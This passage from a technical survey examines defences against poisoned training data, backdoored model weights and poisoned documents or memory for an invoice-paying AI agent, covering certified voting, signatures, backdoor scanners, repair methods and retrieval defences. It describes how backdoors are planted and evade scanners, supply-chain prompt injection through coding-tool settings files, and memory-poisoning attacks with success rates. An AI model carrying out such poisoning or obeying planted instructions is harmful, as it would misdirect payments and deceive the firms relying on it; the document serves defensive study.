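Ghitu and Wicker report an eight-token stability horizon, but it holds only against an attacker who changes a single example. With nine changes, the certificate covers about one token on average. Their headline figure of more than 90% validity at nine changes depends on certifying prompts in batches. When prompts were certified one at a time, which is closer to the invoice agent's situation, the figure was 26% to 55%.

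They conclude that supervised fine-tuning is substantially more secure than preference training. That may be true, but the two sets of experiments differed in too many ways to establish it. One used 500 shards and the other 20, and the models were different. The tasks also differed. Choosing among 150 tools is a narrower task than open conversation, where clean models disagree more because there are many acceptable ways to begin an answer.

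In a separate test with an actual attack, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that a model would mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration, whenever the prompt ended with an ordinary question. They measured success as how much more often answers mentioned the subject than a clean model's did. In the two cases they highlight, voting cut the success rate from 48.9% to 5.7% and from 40.5% to 2.9%. Voting lowered the rate in all 24 comparisons, though some single models already had low rates, down to 1.3%.

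The certificates don't explain these measurements. With 10% of the data poisoned, practically all 20 shards contain poison, so the counting argument guarantees nothing. The training schedule may account for part of the drop. The single model trained for 5,000 steps and each shard model for only 250, so the shard models had less opportunity to learn anything, including the backdoor. Testing one shard model alone would have helped to separate the effect of voting from that of shorter training.

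### Whether the budgets are realistic

Souly and colleagues found in their pretraining experiments that 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor. Guaranteeing a decision against 250 added items requires a gap of 501 votes, so a vendor would need at least 501 shards, and with exactly 501 the vote would have to be unanimous. The 500-shard agent is one shard short. If the attacker edited existing items instead of adding new ones, the gap would have to be 1,001.

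The number of poisoned fine-tuning samples a vendor needs to guard against depends on the task. Boisvert and colleagues planted a backdoor that worked in 97.1% of tasks with 100 poisoned samples among about 4,000. Covering those takes at least 201 shards, which leaves each model about 20 samples. Their web-browsing agent needed 454 poisoned samples among about 45,000, so covering them would take at least 909 shards of about 50 samples. The tool-calling experiment shows that some tasks can be learned from 100 examples per shard, at least when the starting model already gets 40% right. It is less clear that 20 would be enough to teach a model to handle invoices. The preference experiments covered only nine changes, far fewer than any number of poisoned samples that has worked in these attacks.

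The certificate is also conservative, because it assumes that one poisoned example can make a shard model write anything the attacker wants. A single bad session among a hundred might have no effect, just as 40 among 4,000 had none in the experiments by Boisvert and colleagues. For attackers who change only labels, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) replaces part of this assumption with calculations that use the inner workings of the shard models. Nobody has yet done the same for a language-model agent trained on whole sessions.

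Counting examples can also be too optimistic. Suppose the vendor's teacher model practised on a supplier portal where somebody had planted a trigger, and 300 recorded sessions passed through that portal. One successful intrusion would then produce 300 poisoned examples. The vendor could hash the website's address instead of the whole session, so that all recordings from a site go to the same shard. Levine and Feizi's proof still holds, because the hash may be any fixed function of the example. The poisoned portal could then corrupt only one vote, however many sessions it affected. But the vendor would need a reliable record of where each session came from, and the shards might be very uneven in size.

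### Poison that reaches every voter

All 500 models in the tool-calling experiment began as the same pretrained model, and Ghitu and Wicker's certificates cover only the data used to fine-tune it. If the pretrained model contains a backdoor that survives fine-tuning, as the one planted by Hu and colleagues did, every shard model can inherit it. An invoice with the trigger could then produce a unanimous vote for the attacker's account. The certified radius would be the largest possible, because no small change to the fine-tuning data would change the outcome of the vote.

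Using several base models would help only if they were not trained on the same poisoned data. With 500 shards divided equally among five unrelated base models, a backdoor in one of them could change at most 100 votes. But developers often collect pretraining text from the same parts of the web, so a poisoned page could reach more than one base model.

The vendor could in principle shard the pretraining corpus too. If it split the 11 trillion tokens that Vassilev and colleagues cite for a very large model into 501 shards, each would hold about 22 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, that is enough to train a model of about 1.1 billion parameters. Few customers would want 501 models of that size in place of one about 500 times as large.

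Voting can protect against triggers planted in the sharded data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this works only if the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison. An odd reference code in an invoice footer meets that condition, but a hidden instruction to change the payee does not, because it may redirect even a clean model.

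*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) removes this condition for small changes to the input. Its method certifies that the answer stays the same when an attacker changes up to a set number of training examples and also alters the input by up to a set distance. One version combines voting over shards with the random input noise used in randomized smoothing. The experiments use two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, but a distance between images is of little use for instructions hidden in text.

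### Bounding the weights directly

A vendor can also train a single model and calculate how far poison could have moved its weights. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) does this by keeping a lower and an upper limit for every weight throughout training. Suppose a training step averages the corrections from 100 examples, each limited to between −1 and 1, and multiplies the average by 0.1. Replacing one example can change the average by at most 0.02 and the weight by at most 0.002, so the range for the weight widens by 0.002. The corrections from clean examples depend on the current weights, so in the next step they are uncertain too, and the ranges keep growing.

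After training, the program checks whether the model gives the same answer for every combination of weights within the ranges. If so, no attacker within the budget could have changed that answer. The budget limits the number of poisoned examples in each batch (the group of examples used in one training step), not the total in the whole dataset.

Training usually takes less than twice as long with this calculation, but the calculation assumes that the poison pushes every weight in its worst direction at once, which no real attack could do. The ranges can therefore become too wide to certify anything, especially in deep networks. Sosnin and colleagues applied the method to small networks that predict electricity use, classify eye scans and estimate steering angles. In a comparison on MNIST with changed labels, voting over 3,000 models always gave stronger guarantees. *Abstract Gradient Training*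 (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) reports running times of about 20 hours for voting and a few seconds for its own method.

Their later work also includes an exact calculation, which avoids much of the exaggeration. For a model with 10 parameters and 128 training points, it reduced the total width of the ranges from 339.7 to 15.3, but took 54 minutes instead of about two seconds. An exact calculation for a language model with billions of parameters is infeasible with this method.

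### Differential privacy as a limit on poison

Differential privacy is a property of training methods that limits how much the result can reveal about any one example. Developers usually achieve it by capping each example's influence on the weights and adding random noise. If a method has this property with parameter $\varepsilon$, changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, showed that this also limits poisoning. After $k$ changes the factor is at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so an attacker who wants to multiply a probability by $\tau$ must change at least

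$$k \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\varepsilon}$$

examples. Suppose clean training has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that pays the thief, and the thief wants to raise this to 50%. Then $\tau$ is 500,000 and its logarithm is about 13.1. The thief needs at least 14 poisoned examples if $\varepsilon = 1$, and at least 132 if $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Requiring more than 250 would take an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.05, and the noise needed for so small a value could make the model much less accurate. The vendor also has no obvious way to establish the one-in-a-million figure for clean training.

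The attacks that Ma and colleagues tried on simple learners did less damage than this bound allows, so the real protection may be better than the formula implies. But many training methods satisfy only a weaker form of differential privacy, which allows a small probability of failure, so their guarantee against poisoning is also weaker.

Differential privacy has been applied at a larger scale than bounds on the weights. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters whose developers used differential privacy throughout training, including pretraining, to protect privacy. They warn that applying it only in fine-tuning leaves the pretraining data unprotected. Doing so also leaves the model unprotected against poisoned pretraining data, as does fine-tuning a shared base model on separate shards.

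### Attackers who watch the training

If a vendor keeps updating its agent from customers' feedback, attackers can see the effect of one batch of poison before preparing the next. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, give a certificate for this situation. They assume that each incoming example is poisoned with a fixed probability, and that the attacker chooses its content after seeing the model's current state. The certificate puts an upper bound on the long-run average harm, whatever strategy the attacker follows.

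Bose and colleagues worked out the limit for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features of the input. They tested the classifiers with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. Their closest application to language models was a linear model that scores how helpful an answer is, using features from the language model BERT. They left deep networks to future work.

The guarantee from voting over shards holds even if the attacker adapts, as long as the total number of poisoned examples stays within the budget and the poisoned examples don't change the clean ones. Reinforcement learning can break the second condition. An agent's actions determine what it sees next, so one poisoned example may change many later sessions that the attacker never touched. If the shard models learn from sessions that the whole ensemble produced, those changes can reach every shard. To keep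 the guarantee, each shard model would have to collect its own sessions and learn only from those.

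## Signatures, scans and repair of a finished model

Only the developer who trains a model can split its training data into shards. The firm with the invoice agent receives a finished model from its vendor, and the vendor probably built it from a model it had downloaded. A seller might tell the firm that the files are the ones the maker released, that the model shows no sign of a backdoor, or that a repair has removed any backdoor it had. Each claim needs its own evidence because proving one does little to establish the others.

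### What a signature proves

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which is 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256 standard. Changing one weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a feasible way to make two different files with the same fingerprint. If the maker publishes the fingerprint and the firm computes the same one from its own copy, the copy is exact. This check would detect an edit to seven neurons, which benchmarks may not reveal.

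The published fingerprint has to be kept where an attacker can't change it. If it is on the same download page as the model, whoever replaces the model can replace the fingerprint too. A digital signature solves this problem. The maker signs the fingerprint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An attacker then has to steal the private key or trick the firm into trusting the wrong public key.

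Some of the files released alongside a model's weights can also hold a backdoor. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing specification therefore puts one signature on a list of fingerprints for all the files. Zeng and colleagues recommend a signed manifest that also records which earlier model a release came from and how developers fine-tuned it. They point to C2PA, a standard first developed to authenticate photographs and video that now also covers models and training datasets, and to AIBOM, an inventory of an AI system's components from the security organisation OWASP.

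The record of ancestry matters because many people run a version of the original release that someone has compressed, fine-tuned or merged with another model. Each of these steps changes the fingerprint, so the maker's signature no longer matches and the firm has to trust whoever made the change.

A build attestation goes further and records how a file was made. For ordinary software, the build service signs a statement that names the source code, its exact version and the build process. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a common framework for such statements. An attestation for a model would list the training code, the data and the starting weights. It would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because a trainer can hide a backdoor in them.

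Hardware attestation helps a firm whose model runs on somebody else's server. The server's processor holds a private key installed by its manufacturer. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads, then signs the fingerprint together with a random number that the firm has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report. If the loading software also fingerprints the weights, the firm can check that the server is running the approved model. The firm must still trust the chip, its manufacturer and the loading software.

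These are cryptographic guarantees about a file's identity. They hold equally well for a model that its own maker has backdoored.

### Valid attestations on malicious packages

A worm called Miasma showed that a valid attestation can provide little assurance. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported that attackers had published more than 90 malicious versions of 32 JavaScript packages under the name @redhat-cloud-services. The malware ran as soon as someone installed a package. It stole access keys for cloud services and code repositories, then used them to publish poisoned versions of other packages that the victim maintained. Three of the 32 packages have names ending in "mcp", which suggests that they connect AI agents to tools.

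Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the intrusion to a GitHub account compromised by a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code. On 29 May the attackers used that account to insert code into Red Hat's repositories. The packages then went out through the legitimate publishing process and, as Microsoft confirms, carried authentic provenance signatures, so the attackers did not have to break any cryptography. A customer who checked those signatures would have correctly concluded that the packages came from Red Hat's pipeline.

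When the worm spread to other maintainers' packages, it forged the attestations. According to Microsoft, it did this through Sigstore, a public signing service that ties signatures to accounts instead of long-lived keys. So anyone who controls the account, or has stolen its login tokens, can obtain a signature. Checking that a package had an attestation would not have protected a customer from the original packages or the later ones.

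Red Hat found that none of its products contained the malicious versions, and closed the incident on 17 June. The worm continued elsewhere. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes a wave in early June that used the settings files of AI coding tools, so a developer could start the malware just by opening a project. For one tool, the planted file contained an instruction for the agent to run the malware as a setup step, which is prompt injection delivered through the supply chain. On 5 June GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories within two minutes.

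Microsoft's advice includes blocking scripts that run on installation and pinning packages to versions known to be good. A firm that pins a package accepts only the exact file it has already examined, no matter who has signed a newer one. Pinning a model in the same way would prevent a later substitution, but would not protect against a backdoor already in the file when the firm examined it.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

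To look for a backdoor in the file itself, the firm or its vendor could use a scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built it on the observation that models tend to memorise the poisoned examples that taught them a backdoor. The scanner needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. It works as follows:

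1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and lets it continue from there. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its tokens. A backdoored model often recites poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It discards duplicates and standard phrases, groups similar outputs, and keeps the text fragments that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping fragments and takes the results from the largest group. Biologists use the same kind of search to find recurring patterns in DNA.
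3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, places each one in front of some simple questions, and scores the effect on the model.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and compares the model's answers with and without each one. If any candidate changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The score in step 3 is an average over the set of questions $P$:

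$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the candidate trigger, $p$ is a question, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the weight of each term. A low score suggests that the candidate may be a real trigger. The attention term $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the question. It is low for a real trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text. The entropy term $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures the model's uncertainty about what to write next, which drops sharply when a trigger forces a fixed output. The divergence term $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the candidate makes the model's normal answer improbable.

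Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. It detected 36 of the 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of the 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few clean models the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence).

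The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because most backdoors also respond to inexact versions of it. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute words the attacker had never used also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and they warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

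Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. A transfer to one particular account is close to a fixed response, so the invoice agent's backdoor might be among the easier ones to find. For fixed outputs, the published version of step 4 checks whether the answers to different questions suddenly resemble each other. An invoice agent's tool calls resemble each other even without a trigger, so the vendor would need to change the test to compare account numbers. A firm that rents its model through an online service can't run the scanner because it doesn't have the weights.

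The method also assumes that the model learned the backdoor from poisoned examples during fine-tuning. If an attacker instead edits a few neurons directly, the model has much less to memorise, so step 1 might produce nothing useful.

### Triggers defined by meaning

A trigger can be a situation, such as an invoice from a packaging supplier arriving in the last week of the year, rather than a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would reveal a trigger of this kind, in this case obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. That text, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have activated the payload. The experiment used plain random sampling instead of Microsoft's full procedure, so it tests the scanner's premise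 more than the scanner itself.

The same work ranks outputs with its own method, based on the model's internal activity. The Harry Potter question ranked second out of 512, behind a meaningless number and just ahead of a line of arithmetic. An analyst who didn't know what to look for might have dismissed all three.

Knowing a backdoor's payload, meaning what it makes the model do, is of limited help in finding its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the payload but not the trigger, which might be, for example, that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that produce the payload, then tried to interpret those changes. This method recovered the triggers of simple backdoors built for the purpose but failed in more realistic settings.

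### When most alarms are false

Zeng and colleagues looked for traces of their own neuron edits in the weights, without comparing them with the original model. Their detector examines the last layer that contains such neurons. Each neuron has two sets of weights that control when it activates and a third that controls what it adds to the output. The detector measures how unusual the sizes of these sets are, whether the two input sets point in the same direction, and whether the output set points towards a particular token. A simple statistical model combines five such features into a probability that someone has edited the file.

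On the test files, the detector flagged 32 of 35 edited models (reported as 91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (reported as 9.7%). Because so few clean models were tested, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. The test may also have been easy, because the edited models in the training and test sets were all variants of the same three originals.

AI agents suggested two of the five features after inspecting edited files. With only those two, the detector found as many edits as with all five but flagged 32.3% of the clean models. The other three features, which lower the false-alarm rate, come from the mathematics of the attack. A defender facing a different kind of edit would not have that information, and Zeng and colleagues have tested the detector only on their own kind of edit.

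They also gave the files to two general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which had up to two hours to inspect each file and could decline to give a verdict. Astra avoided false alarms by leaving 99% of the clean files undecided. Opus cleared 96 of the 103 clean files, but also 47 of the 114 edited ones.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how common altered models are. Suppose 1 in 1,000 downloadable models has been altered in this way. Among 100,000 models, the detector would flag about 91 of the 100 altered ones and about 9,670 of the 99,900 clean ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be real.

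| Detector | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged | Real alarms if 1 model in 1,000 is edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five weight features | 91.4% | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Astra's figure is based on one false alarm among 103 clean files, so it could easily be several times too high or too low. The feature-based detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be real. Establishing a rate that low would require testing more than 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

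The 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, as nobody knows the real proportion. A firm with reason for suspicion, such as an employee leaving the vendor after a dispute, might put the chance at 1 in 10. The same alarm would then be correct about half the time. If the proportion is 1 in 1,000, a model that passes the feature-based scan has roughly a 1 in 10,500 chance of containing such an edit, provided the detector works as well on other models as it did in the test. The scan does not change the odds of other kinds of backdoor.

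An alarm from a scan is a reason to investigate. Zeng and colleagues suggest comparing a suspicious file with the model it supposedly came from, because their attack changes a few sets of weights a lot, while fine-tuning and compression change many weights slightly. The comparison requires a trustworthy copy of the original, so this is another use for signatures.

### Backdoors that no scan can find

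Better scanners could reduce false alarms, but they would still miss the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues. A backdoor is undetectable in this sense if no test that runs in a feasible time can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one much better than guessing. Their theorems differ in what the defender can see, which models they cover and which mathematical problems they assume to be hard.

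| What the defender can examine | Models covered | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Any classifier | Forging a digital signature |
| Weights and training data | Linear classifiers built on random Fourier features | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) |
| Weights and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random units | Finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy measurements |

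In the theorem for any classifier, the attacker adds a signature checker to the model, and the model then gives the attacker's answer whenever the input contains a valid signature. The theorem's guarantee does not cover defenders who can read the weights, and they might notice the checker.

The random Fourier features in the table's second row are fixed, wave-like functions of the input. An honest trainer picks the direction of each wave at random from a bell curve, then trains only a linear layer on top. A malicious trainer picks directions that look as random but share a pattern along one secret direction. Moving an input slightly along the secret direction shifts the waves together and reverses the classifier's decision. Spotting the pattern in the weights would require solving the lattice problem.

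This second theorem is probably not very relevant to today's language models. It covers classifiers whose random directions stay exactly as the trainer picked them. A language model also starts from random weights, but training changes them throughout the network. A pattern hidden at the start might not survive, though nobody has proved this either way.

The signature theorem is closer to practice for a model that customers can only query, but the attacker still has to fit a signature into the input. A common type of signature has 512 bits, or about 100 capital letters and digits. That would look strange in an invoice footer, though a scanned page with a million pixels has ample room for it. The language model would also have to check the signature with the computation it performs on each token, which is far harder to set up than teaching it to recognise a phrase.

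In practice, though, most attackers don't need such a backdoor, because poisoning the training data is easier. Backdoors planted that way do leave traces, as the 36 detections out of 41 show. Kaneko's result on learning from poisoned labels also limits what an attacker can hide by poisoning alone.

These objections do not rule out an undetectable backdoor in a language model. If the assumptions hold, no scanner can find every backdoor in every kind of model, so the firm should distrust a seller who promises such a scanner. The theorems do allow for a scanner that finds only certain kinds of backdoor.

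### Correcting answers without finding the backdoor

A defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved this for tasks whose correct answers follow a sufficiently regular rule. In the simplest case, inputs are strings of 0s and 1s, and the correct rule $f$ is linear, which means that the answer for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their answers. To find the answer for an input $x$, the defender picks a random string $r$, queries the model on $x + r$ and on $r$, and uses

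$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$$

Because $r$ is random, $x + r$ is also a completely random string, and any trigger in $x$ disappears. If the model is wrong on at most 1% of all possible inputs, both answers are correct at least 98% of the time. The defender repeats this with new random strings and takes the most common result, which makes an error very unlikely. The method needs no access to the weights and, unlike randomized smoothing, works for triggers of any size.

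The theorems cover only tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or can be approximated from a small number of regular patterns. The model must also be right on nearly all random inputs. Paying invoices meets neither condition. An invoice combined with random text is no longer an invoice, and no formula recovers the right payee from the agent's responses to two pages of meaningless text. The method might suit a small numerical model that scores fraud risk from a few amounts, if the correct score is close to linear.

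### Pruning, retraining and decoy backdoors

Defenders repair a language model by changing its weights, then measure how often the backdoor still works. In pruning, one of the older methods, the defender runs the model on ordinary inputs, removes neurons that stay inactive, and fine-tunes the rest to restore any lost ability. This is thought to work because neurons responsible for a backdoor do little until the trigger appears. Zeng and colleagues edited neurons that fit this description, choosing ones with almost no effect on normal predictions. They caution that this makes the neurons good candidates for pruning but doesn't prove that any particular pruning rule would remove the payload.

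Fine-tuning on clean data often leaves backdoors in place, and this seems especially true of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training only a small adapter. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, found LoRA notably ineffective at removing backdoors from a poisoned pretrained model. The usual explanation is that an adapter can change the model in only a few directions. Luong and Chen argue that the greater problem is that the changes are too weak to override what the model has already learned.

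Repair is easier if the defender knows something about the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) uses this knowledge to edit the model's weights directly. Across six attacks and two model families, its method left a lower attack success rate than any alternative tested, and it completely removed a backdoor that inserted malicious code. It also changed the models' normal output the least. A firm could combine it with a scanner, provided that the scanner recovers the trigger.

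Finding where a model recognises the trigger isn't enough to repair it, because the features that detect the trigger may not control the behaviour that follows. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It identified internal features that separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Some of these features had no control over the language switch, but suppressing certain other features stopped it.

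Backdoors in adapters may be easier to isolate, because the defender can leave the separate original weights alone. A Russian news report from November, *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"; Antipov, 2026), describes a method that finds and removes the directions in an adapter through which the trigger acts. It cut the attack success rate from nearly 100% to under 10% without retraining the suspicious weights, and the model kept the skills gained from the adapter.

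*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) examines this kind of repair. Removing a single direction from each part of the adapter reduced the backdoor's measured success rate to 0.0% in models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, but traces of the backdoor remained, and further training could bring it back. A vendor that fine-tunes a repaired adapter would therefore have to test it again, particularly if the new data might contain poison.

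Antipov also describes a method for vendors who suspect their fine-tuning data is poisoned. They add several blocks to the model before training and steer any malicious behaviour into one of them. Setting a control value to zero then switches that block off. The attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 10% in most tests, which covered four model families and three kinds of attack. The vendor has to set this up before training, so the method can't help a firm that downloads a finished model.

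Several groups have tried to remove a backdoor with an unknown trigger from a finished model by first planting one of their own. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that training a model to ignore one trigger can also make it ignore others that the training never mentioned. A defender could therefore plant a harmless backdoor and train it away, hoping the attacker's backdoor disappears too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) takes the same approach and relies on internal mechanisms that different backdoors share. Antipov describes a variant in which researchers make several copies of the suspect model, plant a different trigger in each, and look for internal components that changed in all of them. They suppress those components and then briefly retrain the model on ordinary tasks.

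This depends on the attacker's backdoor resembling the defender's. If both sides create their backdoors by fine-tuning, the backdoors may well use similar mechanisms. But an attacker who edits six neurons in the last layer has no obvious reason to use those mechanisms, and an attacker who knows about the defence could try to avoid them.

The firm also has no direct way to tell whether such a repair worked. Researchers can report an attack success rate of 0% or 10% because they planted the backdoor and know the trigger. A firm that doesn't know the trigger can measure only whether the agent still handles ordinary invoices, which it did before the repair. Even a known rate of 10% would be too high for payments, since an attacker can keep sending invoices. The repair also changes the model's fingerprint, so the maker's signature no longer matches and the firm needs a new one from whoever did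 the repair.

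## Poisoned documents and poisoned memory

A model with sound weights can still pay the wrong account if it reads a false price list or recalls a false note. Training data stops changing once the vendor finishes the model, so a certificate about that data lasts as long as the weights do. But the firm's supplier files and the agent's memory change every day, so a check the firm runs on Monday doesn't cover the emails that arrive on Tuesday.

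The agent also adds to its own memory. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, writes this as $M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$, where $M_t$ is the memory after session $t$, $\tau_t$ is the full record of that session, and $U$ is the memory system's update procedure. The record includes the text of the supplier's PDF, so a supplier without write access can still plant a note. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), agents with long-term memory currently tend to keep every interaction, and an agent that handles email takes in text from anyone who knows its address.

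Document and memory stores are easier to defend than training data in one respect: a defender can leave out a document without retraining the model. The defender can therefore use a single model to answer the same question several times from different selections of documents and compare the results.

### How often the attacks work

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that planted text does harm only if the agent saves it (perhaps after summarising it), a later search retrieves it, and the model then acts on it. Published success rates depend on which of these stages the researchers included.

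*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker can add entries directly to the store that the agent searches. The researchers planted 20 entries among 23,000 records of past driving, 4 among 10,000 encyclopedia passages and 2 among 700 medical-record cases. They designed the entries to come up whenever a query contained a short trigger. In tests with the trigger, the search returned only poisoned entries 81.2% of the time on average, and the attack achieved its final effect, such as a collision, 62.6% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary queries fell by less than one percentage point. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, so the 62.6% is a poor guide to how current models would react. The retrieval rate may be a better guide to current systems, since it depends on the search component.

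*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that plants records in an agent's memory through ordinary queries, without direct access to the store. Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, puts its success rate at about 98% for getting records into a shared memory and 76% to 99% for the whole attack.

Coding agents read the files they work on, so attackers can also poison those files. In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) prepared code repositories so that an agent doing a normal job would trigger malicious code. The attack worked on more than 60% of repositories on average, and on more than 90% when the goal was to insert a backdoor into the software. These rates assume the attacker gets about five to eight tries per repository and revises the attack after each failure. In one comparison, a single try without rehearsal leaked data from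 only 2.9% of repositories. Rehearsing on a different agent also helps, since repositories that had leaked data under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did so under three other harnesses 78.6% of the time.

### Answering from each document separately

Answering from retrieved text is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An agent normally puts all the passages it retrieves into one context, where a single malicious passage can redirect the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence called RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question once from each passage alone, so that one poisoned passage can corrupt only one answer.

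For multiple-choice questions, a simple vote combines the answers. For free text, a program extracts the keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and drops those below a threshold. The model writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. Another version adds up the probabilities that the model gives each possible next token after reading each passage. A poisoned passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

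Suppose the invoice agent looks up a supplier's account in this way and one of ten passages is poisoned. With the settings for short answers, the threshold is two mentions when all ten passages produce an answer. The attacker's account has only one mention, so it is discarded unless a genuine passage also mentions it. But the threshold falls as more passages are irrelevant and produce no answer. If five or fewer produce one, a single mention is enough to survive. A fact that the firm has recorded in only one place therefore gets little protection.

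To certify an answer, the program starts from the genuine passages that would remain if the attacker's passages displaced the lowest-ranked ones. It works out which keywords would survive whatever the attacker wrote and which ones the attacker could add or exclude. It then runs the model on every possible combination and keeps the worst result. The table gives results for two models with 7 billion parameters, on 100 questions per dataset.

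| Task | Correct without an attack | Certified correct with 1 poisoned passage in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (RealtimeQA) | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| Short answers (RealtimeQA) | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Short answers (Natural Questions) | 53–62% | 26–36% |

If five of ten passages are poisoned, nothing can be certified. Two known attacks succeeded in up to 97% of short-answer tests on an undefended system, and RobustRAG kept their success rate to 15% or less.

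The certification procedure needs clean passages and the correct answer, so Xiang and colleagues run it in advance on test questions. From a certified accuracy of 38%, the firm knows what to expect on similar questions, but not whether today's answer about the packaging supplier is one of the safe ones. The experiments also used questions that a single passage can answer. Checking an invoice against both a contract and a price list would need a different procedure.

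The guarantee depends above all on the attacker controlling only a few of the retrieved passages. Xiang and colleagues defend this assumption for web search, where capturing most of the top results is hard. The assumption is much weaker for a folder to which suppliers can add documents. Twenty poisoned entries are a tiny share of a store of 23,000, but if the search returns only those entries, every vote goes to a poisoned answer. For this reason, Chen and colleagues argue that answering from each passage separately can do little to stop their attack.

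### Keeping the documents that agree

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to choose which documents to trust. A small model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. A program then finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked documents to break ties. The main model answers from the full text of those documents.

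Long answers suffer less because the model works from whole documents instead of keywords. When GPT-4o-mini wrote biographies, the method scored 80.1 out of 100 without an attack and 77.9 with a malicious instruction in the top-ranked document. RobustRAG scored 61.2 and 60.4.

The accompanying theorem covers attackers who control up to a fifth of the retrieved documents. The chance that a malicious document gets through approaches zero as the number of documents grows, if the contradiction checker is accurate enough. For ten documents, two of them malicious, the formula requires the checker to wrongly report contradictions between honest answers less than about 6% of the time. At that limit, it must also miss fewer than about 14% of the contradictions between honest and malicious answers. The checker in the experiments is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult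 one, so it may not meet either condition.

Preferring higher-ranked documents helps only if rank reflects reliability. Search engine companies have spent decades resisting manipulation of their rankings, but the invoice agent's search ranks documents by closeness in meaning, which a document's writer can influence. The firm would do better to rank signed contracts above emailed price lists.

### Signed memories and random draws

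Both defences assume a fixed collection that an outsider has already poisoned. Sharma's defence, SMSR (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval), is for a memory that the agent keeps writing to.

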